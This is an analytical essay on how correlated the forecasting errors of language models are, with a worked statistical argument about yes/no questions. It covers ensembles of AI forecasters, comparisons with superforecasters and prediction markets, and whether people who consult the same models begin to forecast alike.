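The lean towards "yes" is separate evidence from the 0.77 correlation, and better evidence of a shared blind spot. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast by one model would change its average error but not the correlation. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, and the mean of their forecasts was about 11 points too high. An unlucky run of outcomes would push all three averages in the same direction, but typically by only about 2 points with 568 independent questions.

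### Why errors on yes/no questions correlate anyway

Suppose two people forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and both give heads a 50% chance every time. Neither has made a mistake, but their errors have a correlation of 1, because both forecasts are off by −0.5 whenever the coin lands heads and +0.5 whenever it lands tails.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when forecasters have some evidence about the outcome. Suppose events happen 40% of the time, two calibrated forecasters each have a Brier score of 0.18, and their signals (the evidence each one has) are independent given the outcome. This means that among the events that happened, knowing one forecaster's probabilities doesn't help predict the other's, and the same is true among the events that didn't.

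The variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is also the Brier score of someone who always forecasts 40%. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals 0.24 minus the Brier score, so here it is 0.06. Calibration also makes the forecast variance equal to the covariance between forecast and outcome. Dividing this covariance by the outcome's variance gives 0.06/0.24 = 0.25, which is how much higher the average forecast is for events that happen than for events that don't. Since the overall average forecast is 40%, those two averages must be 55% and 30%.

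Each forecaster's average error is therefore −0.45 when the event happens and +0.30 when it doesn't, a gap of 0.75. Their signals are otherwise independent, so this gap accounts for all of the covariance between their errors, which is 0.75² × 0.24 = 0.135. Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.18, so the correlation is 0.135/0.18 = 0.75.

In general, the correlation for two such forecasters is their Brier score divided by the variance of the outcome:

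| Brier score of each forecaster | Events happen 30% of the time | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Less accurate forecasters have more highly correlated errors because more of each error comes from the outcome they failed to predict, which is the same for all of them. The three models' average Brier score was 0.175, so a correlation of 0.77 could arise even if the models shared few or no mistakes.

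It could also hide a large one, because the table assumes calibration. Suppose two forecasters always say 0% or 100% and are right 82% of the time. Their Brier scores are again 0.18, and if their mistakes are independent given the outcome, their errors correlate at only about 0.17. Spiro's models were overconfident, though not to that extreme, so the right benchmark for them is probably below the one in the table. We can't tell how far from the average correlation and the Brier scores alone.

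Kim and colleagues avoided this problem on the leaderboards by looking at which wrong answer the models chose. This method can't work for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. In their third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. This test is more vulnerable to the problem because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings before calculating a correlation, so any quirk in the human rating appears in both errors.

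### Fairer comparisons

One remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the worked example, it would be zero in both groups. Anyone with the 568 forecasts and outcomes could run this check in minutes. Fortuna and Bertalanič did something similar for forecasts of quantities. They removed the part of the error that depended on the true value, and a correlation of at least 0.60 remained.

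When forecasts are correlated, the forecasters may share knowledge rather than a mistake. If a strong favourite loses, every well-informed forecaster will have given it a high chance of winning. Their forecasts will therefore be correlated across the losing favourites, even though they all judged the odds correctly.

People answering the same questions at the same time would be a useful baseline. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* by Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), but does not say whether that range comes from yes/no questions or from quantities, so it should not be used as a baseline for these questions. If events happened 40% of the time, two calibrated people whose signals were independent given the outcome, and who were each as accurate as the whole Metaculus community (a Brier score of 0.084), would have errors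 that correlate at 0.35. Most individuals are less accurate than the community, which would raise the figure, although overconfidence could lower it.

The range also looks low for some quantities. A rough calculation gives an error correlation of at least a third for the private first guesses in Becker's experiment with pictures.

A researcher can distinguish shared mistakes from shared information by checking calibration on the questions where models agree. If several models all give about 80% and 80% of those events happen, the models have no common bias on that set, however closely they agree. If only 60% happen, the models share a bias. Spiro reports this kind of bias for each model separately. When a model gave a probability near 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time.

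### Newer models, with and without web search

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, all without search, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for questions settled by the end of 2024, whose answers the Claude models could have seen in training, and 0.62 for questions settled after June 2025. The increase was concentrated among the Claude models.

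Squared errors also depend on the outcome. If two models always forecast 30%, both have a squared error of 0.49 when an event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated. Models that can't determine the answer and sensibly forecast close to the overall frequency will therefore have similar errors. Li and colleagues describe the leading models as converging on "the same hedged predictions", which fits this explanation.

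*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from different companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on forecasting all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. Each model gave probabilities for a win by either side and for a draw, both with and without web search. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943.

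Averaging the seven forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. That gain equals the spread of the forecasts around their average, so the models' probabilities typically differed from the average by about 4 percentage points. With a typical score of about 0.52, the gain also implies that the models' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.99.

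Most of the error that the seven models shared was uncertainty about football that the bookmakers could not remove either. Two hours before kick-off, Gemini with web search scored 0.497, while the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. The 0.99 figure is therefore weak evidence that the models made the same avoidable mistakes. If the models shared a large blind spot, the bookmakers had it too, though 104 matches are too few to rule out a small one that the bookmakers did not have.

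Not all recent models make such similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues compared five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, giving them research gathered in advance. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained specially for forecasting differed more, with comparable accuracy. This comparison also covers forecasts rather than errors, but it shows that good models don't have to give nearly identical answers.

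The highest directly reported correlation between models' errors, 0.96, comes from stock picking. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. A Buy counted as correct if the price had risen about a month later. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all said Buy about 96% of the time, even after the market had fallen.

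When the models rate every stock a Buy, they are all wrong whenever a stock falls, so their errors are bound to match even if Buy is usually the right call. The small gain from agreement is more telling, as unanimous Buys were right only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these stocks rose in general.

Zhang also excluded Holds, counting only cases in which all three models issued a Buy or Sell. At most about 30 of DeepSeek's 205 Sells can have been in those cases. The models therefore disagreed more than the 0.96 suggests, because one often issued a Sell while another issued a Hold.

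### Possible causes

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different companies might err alike: they learn from similar text, companies tune them on people's ratings of their answers, and their underlying networks have similar designs. Models that search the web may also find the same pages. Spiro did not test any of these explanations, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

Architecture seems to explain only a little of why models make the same errors. On the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, two models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for other features. Two models from the same company did so 6.6 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the 30 points by which the average pair exceeded random choice. Models with the same architecture are often variants of one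 original, so even the 7.6 points may partly reflect shared training text. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. But nearly all current language models use some form of the transformer architecture, so comparisons among them can't show how much it contributes to their shared errors.

The main argument that training text causes the shared errors is that models from different companies and families make similar errors, though they have less else in common. Spiro also found that people's errors followed a similar pattern. On Metaculus questions settled before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the community's average errors by topic had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. On technology questions, both leaned towards "yes" by 25 points. The models could have learned this lean from what people wrote. However, the comparison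 covers only five topics, and both sets of errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Jiang and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that developers train models partly on text produced by other models. Training otherwise identical models on different text would be a decisive test, but it would be expensive.

Some evidence suggests that tuning makes models more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports, in a preliminary analysis, that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens the tendency of more capable models to make similar mistakes. Tuning on human ratings is slightly different. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that models tuned on ratings gave less varied answers, but that study looked at variety within a single model rather than similarity between models. Tuning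 can also make a model less like others, as it did for the specially trained forecaster in Aitchison and colleagues' test.

Shared search results can't explain the errors on the leaderboards, the estimation questions or Spiro's forecasts, because those models answered without searching. They may still add to shared errors when models can search. In the World Cup test, the models mentioned betting markets or odds in their written explanations 60 percentage points more often when search was available. A model that follows the odds takes on the bookmakers' errors along with their knowledge, as many investors did before the Brexit vote. But the models' use of search ranged from 48% to 100% of the forecasts in which it was available, and the reported correlation of 0.943 combines forecasts made with and without search.

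A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes an experiment in which models that each received a different part of the evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than models that all received the same evidence. Models given the same evidence can still make different forecasts. In Aitchison and colleagues' test, Grok 4's forecasts differed from the other models' even though the researchers had gathered the background material before any model made a forecast.

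## Does combining several models' forecasts improve accuracy?

Recent models often make similar forecasts, which limits how much averaging them can improve accuracy. The average forecast's Brier score will be at least as good as its typical member's, but in most tests, combining models has beaten a good single model only narrowly or not at all.

### The "silicon crowd" of 2024

In an early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, for probabilities on 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers took the median of all the answers. They compared it with the median forecast of the people in the tournament, 925 of whom made at least one forecast.

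The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' score was still better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, although they leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57% when 45% of the events happened.

GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to. But there were too few questions to distinguish it statistically from any other model except Coral, which did much worse than the rest.

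Thirty-one questions are too few to measure small differences reliably, because Brier scores vary so much from question to question. Their standard deviation was 0.12 for the models' median and 0.19 for the people's. The standard error of the difference is therefore about √[(0.12² + 0.19²)/31], or 0.04, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.08. The models could have been considerably better than the people, or as far behind them as a forecaster who always says 50%.

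The models also passed Schoenegger and colleagues' test for equivalence with the human crowd, which treated any difference in score below 0.081 as negligible. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, points out that by this standard the human crowd would be equivalent to someone who always answers 50%. The standard would also count superforecasters as equivalent to ordinary participants on Good Judgment Open, although superforecasters are known to be more accurate. Their combined forecasts have scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of ordinary participants (lower is better).

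A difference of 0.02 would matter in practice. If scores varied as much as they did in this study, a researcher would need roughly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing the two crowds question by question would reduce that number, though probably not to as few as 31, because both crowds tend to score badly on the same surprising outcomes.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters in 2026

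The best AI systems have since matched or nearly matched superforecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new questions, takes half its questions from forecasting platforms and half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting platforms. Superforecasters had led the best models by 0.017 Brier points earlier that year, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

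The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the questions the latest models answered, so the benchmark has to adjust scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The human sample is also small. According to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' score on the platform questions is based on only 57 settled questions.

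Metaculus's tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. From January to April 2026, ten of the site's professional forecasters ("Pros") competed against the ten best bots on 99 questions, with each side's forecasts combined into one.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pro team | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
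| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On a yes/no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was typically about 1% lower.

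The two teams scored nearly the same, but nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot. One likely reason is that the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots worked separately. This would have made each Pro more accurate but reduced the gain from combining their forecasts, as with the Estimize users who had looked at the consensus.

Metaculus also tested how many bots to combine, ranking them on questions that the Pros hadn't answered. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, with no clear difference between sizes. Larger teams scored lower, and those of 50 or more were clearly worse, because each added bot was weaker than the ones before. The gain from combining a few good bots is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 2.5%. This may understate the benefit of combining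 forecasts, since many of the bots already average several forecasts internally.

### The best mix of five forecasts

Metaculus added bots in order of skill, while Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic asked which forecasts complement each other. Mantic is a London company that builds forecasting systems, and its bot came fourth in the 2026 Metaculus tournament.

Their 113 test questions came from the April–June 2025 tournament, and they collected three forecasts per question from each of their five models. One of the five was the specially trained model, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They then assumed a limit of five forecasts per question and scored every way of dividing those five among the models, with no more than three from any one, which gave 101 possible teams. The score was 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

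| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the gap between the best team overall and the best team without that model. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, although it ranked third when the models forecast alone. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could replace each other with almost no loss of accuracy. Both results fit the theory of correlated errors.

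No model could supply more than three of a team's five forecasts, so the best team had to use more than one model. In a further test without this limit, the researchers varied the weights on three models freely and could give all the weight to one. The best weights were 56% on the specially trained model, 26% on Gemini and 18% on GPT-5. Mixing only Gemini and GPT-5 gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model brought the gain to about 2.7 points.

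These are small amounts. On this scale, 1.7 points corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 70.8% instead of 70%. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and Aitchison and colleagues say that the order of the models' contributions is more trustworthy than their size. If dropping Grok 4 typically moved the team's forecast by 3 to 5 percentage points, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the difference at between 0.6 and 1 point, which would make the evidence for its contribution suggestive. But the researchers also chose the best of 101 teams using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, which favours whichever model did well on those questions by chance. A second set of questions would show whether Grok 4's contribution was more than luck.

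*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) appears to offer stronger support for variety. Douven collected forecasts from 15 models without web search and used 160 older questions to set each model's weight. On 94 newer questions, settled after every model's training data ended, the weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. The weights were larger for models whose errors were less like the others' (a correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to the models' own accuracy.

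However, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 on those questions, so most of the improvement could have come from learning to discount overconfident models. Douven also found a formula based on only two models' forecasts that scored 0.243. Its forecasts are always cautious because it can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%. The models' forecasts contained little information about these questions for any method to combine.

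### Why pooling failed in the venture tournament

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, reached a less favourable conclusion about combining forecasts. They took 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and asked a range of models which project in each pair would raise more. They collected all the forecasts before fundraising ended. They then used each model's choices to rank all the projects and compared the rankings with the final amounts raised.

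| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Top three models combined | 0.69 |
| Best of three human investors | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and that investor combined | 0.67 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |

Only one of the pairs tested, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, did better than the best model alone, and the improvement of 0.03 was not statistically significant. Larger pools did worse, especially those that included weak models. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds human judgment to a more accurate AI forecast and makes the result worse.

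Hogarth's formula, adapted to two forecasters of unequal skill, explains why the investor didn't help. The average of two forecasts has a correlation of (r₁ + r₂)/√[2(1 + c)] with the outcome, or approximately that for rankings, where r₁ and r₂ are the forecasts' own correlations with the outcome and c is their correlation with each other. With correlations of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.45 for the investor, the average beats Gemini alone only if c is below about 0.29. The experts' correlations with the top models ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.58, so most of these combinations were unlikely to improve accuracy. Giving the investor less weight would have done less harm, but it wouldn't have helped much unless the investor's ranking contained information that Gemini's lacked.

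This result and the one from Aitchison and colleagues can both hold, partly because the forecasters in the venture tournament differed much more in skill. Aitchison's five models all scored within a few points of one another, so adding a different one lowered accuracy only slightly. In the venture tournament, some forecasters did little better than chance, and giving each of them an equal vote lowered accuracy considerably.

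The two studies also differ in that one scored probabilities and the other scored rankings. Averaging probabilities pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, which improves the score of overconfident forecasters even when they all have the same information. Rankings don't include a level of confidence, so pooling them can't help in this way.

Each study's favoured strategy also benefited from hindsight. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team, and Csaszar and colleagues the best single model, after seeing the outcomes. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that Gemini would come first. When the researchers repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated at only about 0.54 with those from the first tournament. Someone who chose a model by its past record would probably have got a good one, but not reliably the best.

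The sample was also small enough to produce odd results. Adding GPT-5, which is about as accurate as GPT-5 Mini, to the best pair lowered the correlation from 0.77 to 0.69. With ordinary correlations, an equal mix of three such forecasters can't score below the average of their separate correlations, which is about 0.72. The drop therefore comes from a few projects changing places in a ranking of 30, and is weak evidence that three models are worse than two.

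Metaculus's test of team size is fairer to both strategies, because the bots were ranked on a separate set of questions. Small teams did somewhat better than the bot with the best record. But in a newer test, Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, gave four models from different companies identical search results on 144 prediction-market questions from September 2026. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, and the average of their forecasts did no better than the best model alone.

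The same study suggests that varying the evidence could matter more than varying the model. When the researchers gave one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, results from different search services, its score changed by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 that separated the four models. For a given question and date, about four in five web pages were returned by only one of the four services. However, most of the difference in scores came from one weak service, and Tao and colleagues didn't test a forecast that pooled all four.

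### Letting models read each other's forecasts

Models can also exchange reasons before their answers are combined. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes/no questions from the same Metaculus tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Each group had three members, either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of the same model. For each question, they also prepared three pieces of background information from Metaculus comments. In some groups every member received all three pieces, and in others each member received a different one.

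The members first made forecasts on their own, then revised them after reading the group's forecasts and reasons. The researchers scored each group's median forecast before and after revision by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Background | Before | After | Change | p-value |
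|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Different models improved by about 4% after reading each other's forecasts, while copies of one model got slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that corrects for running four tests. The contrast between mixed and same-model groups is better evidence. With shared background, their changes differed by 0.04, or about 2.5 standard errors by a rough calculation.

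Schneider and Schramm suggest that a model learns little from reading arguments from copies of itself, because the copies have the same biases. This is consistent with the debates that Fortuna and Bertalanič staged, in which teams of small models came to agree without reducing their shared error.

Dividing the background was meant to test whether models could pool separate facts, as the 100 analysts with private sources might if they talked. The test didn't work because the background was of little use. Models given all of it made first forecasts that were not significantly better than those of models given none. The study therefore doesn't show how much models would gain from discussing useful evidence.

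The "before" column may be more useful for building an ensemble. Before discussion, the median of three different models beat the median of three copies by 0.042 with divided background and by 0.024 with shared background. The paper doesn't test these differences for significance, but both are at least as large as the gain from deliberation. Mixing models also takes one round of forecasts instead of two.

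### Do AI forecasts add to a market price or a human crowd?

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. If it does, events should happen more often than the price implies when its forecast is above the price, and less often when its forecast is below.

Suppose a market gives each of many events a 60% chance. A model gives half of them 70% and the other half 50%, and the events in those halves happen 62% and 58% of the time. The model's forecasts differ from the market's in the right direction but by too much, so its Brier score of 0.2460 is worse than the market's 0.2400. A blend with 80% of the weight on the market gives forecasts of 62% and 58% and scores 0.2396. Adding the model improves on the market's forecast, but detecting so small an improvement would take a very large number of questions.

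The clearest positive result comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a specialised AI forecasting system. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but the best blend of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. The researchers scored each question using weights fitted to the other questions, to avoid overstating the blend's accuracy. On the market questions from ForecastBench, the system was more accurate than the market consensus, and adding the consensus did not improve its forecasts.

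In ForecastGym, by contrast, the market scored 0.176, well ahead of every model, and even a blend of model and market forecasts weighted towards the market did slightly worse than the market alone. When a model's forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points, the price tended to move further away from the model's forecast over the following days, as one would expect if traders had information that the models lacked. For one album that sold 61,000 in its first week, the market gave a 99% chance of sales above 50,000, while every search service returned projections of at most 46,000.

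Tao and colleagues asked a model to diagnose why the AI forecasts trailed the market on the questions where the gap was largest. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasting models lacked as to evidence they had misread. Averaging forecasts can't supply information that all the models lack, such as a set of sales figures. The mean forecast of the four models was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

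The results may differ because AIA Forecaster is a purpose-built system, while ForecastGym used fairly simple agents that could not choose their own searches. How researchers control the evidence also matters. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had closed, using filters meant to exclude later pages, one service returned material that nearly revealed the answer for 92% of questions. A model given such material would appear to know things the market had missed. ForecastGym avoided this by saving its search results while the questions were still open.

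Evidence on adding AI to a human crowd is thinner. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better still, at 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. This shows that the people had information that the models lacked. The experiment doesn't show whether the models also had information that the people lacked, because the researchers did not compare the averages with the human median alone.

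ForecastBench, which shows forecasters a market price before they answer, provides a much larger test. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price they had been shown. But the benchmark's own basic models would also have done better by repeating the older price unchanged.

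Many entries stayed close to the market price, and 77 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with it. Averaging such forecasts mostly counts the market again. Cassi's system came closest to showing an advantage of its own, beating the newer price by 0.022 Brier points with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004. Others had singled it out before Dominus ran the tests, so it wasn't simply the luckiest of 527 entries. But Dominus could not tell whether the system had looked up a more recent price before answering.

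## Do people who consult the same models start to forecast alike?

When many people ask the same few models for help, part of each person's forecast comes from a common source. The help may well make each person more accurate, but it may also replace separate errors, which would have cancelled in an average, with a shared error that averaging doesn't remove.

### When a better tool makes the group worse

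*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a similar problem among employers who screen job applicants with the same software. Critics already worried that a shared algorithm could fail everywhere at once in unusual conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions in ordinary conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own judgment.

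Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in a random order. A firm's own interviewers rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. A screening program ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time. But two firms that use the program get the same ranking, while two sets of interviewers make independent mistakes. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

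| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the program, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, down from 44% when both used interviewers, and the chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 88% to 85%. When the first firm to choose overlooks the outstanding applicant, the second firm's interviewers evaluate the remaining applicants again and pick the right person 70% of the time. A second firm that uses the program takes the next name on the same list, which is right only half the time.

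The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average hire is worth about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example, the loss is about 4%. The result also depends on how ranking errors arise. Sharing an algorithm has no effect under one standard model. Under another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

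Forecasters don't compete for a limited supply of right answers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. They may instead lose some of the benefit of averaging their forecasts, and the size of that loss depends on how independent they were to begin with. Suppose each of 100 people typically misses by 1 point, and a model whose errors are unrelated to theirs typically misses by half a point. Each person sensibly gives the model four fifths of the weight, which cuts their typical miss to 0.45 points.

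| Errors of the 100 people | Typical miss of their average, without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The model makes the first crowd's average four times worse. It improves the second crowd's average because that crowd already shared a large error. The improvement would be smaller if the model had learned the same error from what people write.

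### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus. ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 gave the public easy access to a language model, and 179 Metaculus questions were open both before and after it. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023, and tested whether the forecast had moved towards the answers that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave to the same question in 2025.

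The community forecast had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But a crowd should move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' answers tended to lie in that direction too. Once Spiro allowed for the actual outcomes, the community rose by an extra 0.23 percentage points when the models were 10 points above it, an effect that was not statistically significant (coefficient 0.023, p = 0.36).

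The 95% interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. Even at the top of that range, the community would have moved less than a tenth of the way towards the models, so a large effect in those first two months looks unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. If the true effect equalled the estimate, a study of this size would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but the study's own standard error implies that it would take about 1,300.

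The models Spiro used did not exist in early 2023, so anyone who consulted ChatGPT that winter may have received a quite different answer, which could hide a real effect. A false effect could also appear if a news story shifted the community's forecasts in January and later entered the models' training text. The forecasts and the models' answers would then agree even if no forecaster had consulted a model, and controlling for the final outcome would remove only part of that agreement.

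Metaculus combines its members' forecasts with a weighted median, which a minority of copiers would barely move. The median also doesn't show whether members' forecasts drew closer together. Spiro found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts, but that variance measures how much the community's forecasts differ from one question to the next, not how much members disagree about the same question.

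Spiro also tested whether the community's errors by topic became more like the models' after ChatGPT's launch, as they should have if people had been absorbing the models' biases. The correlation was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 on later questions. The later figure rests on five topics and 60 questions, of which eight were about technology and six about health. With eight questions, luck alone would typically shift a topic's average error by about 10 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the later correlation runs from −0.93 to 0.80, and by Spiro's own test, the change could easily be due to chance.

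Metaculus members also had little reason to follow a model, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of the models Spiro tested. The best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters, so forecasters have more reason to defer to them than they did in 2023. The early record is therefore weak evidence about what forecasters do today.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the rouble's exchange rate. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The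 control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so no group worked without AI.

The table gives errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average individual error, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
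| Error of the group's median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Individual errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the biased one. The biased assistant did surprisingly well because of a question about the bitcoin network's computing speed, which is an enormous number. Many people may have confused that speed with bitcoin's price in dollars. The biased assistant's users gave much higher figures and were less likely to make that mistake.

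Without that question, people with the biased assistant were still 29% more accurate than the control group on average, but their median was nearly twice as far from the truth. The assistant's own answers were too high on all six questions, by as much as 471% for the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. It seems to have prevented some wild guesses while pulling the middle of the group away from the right answer. The method description doesn't make fully clear whether the last two rows measure the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors, but this interpretation fits either. The superforecasting assistant improved both individual forecasts and the median.

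Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that AI help did not consistently harm or improve the crowd's accuracy. That is a fair conclusion to draw from six questions, especially since they set the bitcoin question aside only after seeing the results.

The study doesn't report how far apart the forecasts were, but its error figures can be used to estimate this roughly. The standard deviation of a group's forecasts can't be smaller than the standard deviation of its absolute errors, or larger than its root mean square error. For the number of flights, this puts the spread at 1.00 or more in the control group and at 0.52 or less in the superforecasting group. By the same calculation, each assistant's users gave forecasts that were closer together than the control group's on at least four of the six questions, after extreme errors were trimmed. For the other two, the limits are too loose to tell.

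Everyone in a group used the same model with the same instructions, which probably made their forecasts converge more than they would in ordinary use, where people choose different models and ask different things. The instructions mattered a good deal, because both assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, yet on five of the six questions one assistant's own answer was too high and the other's was too low. If a crowd had been divided between the two assistants, its forecasts might have fallen on both sides of the true value.

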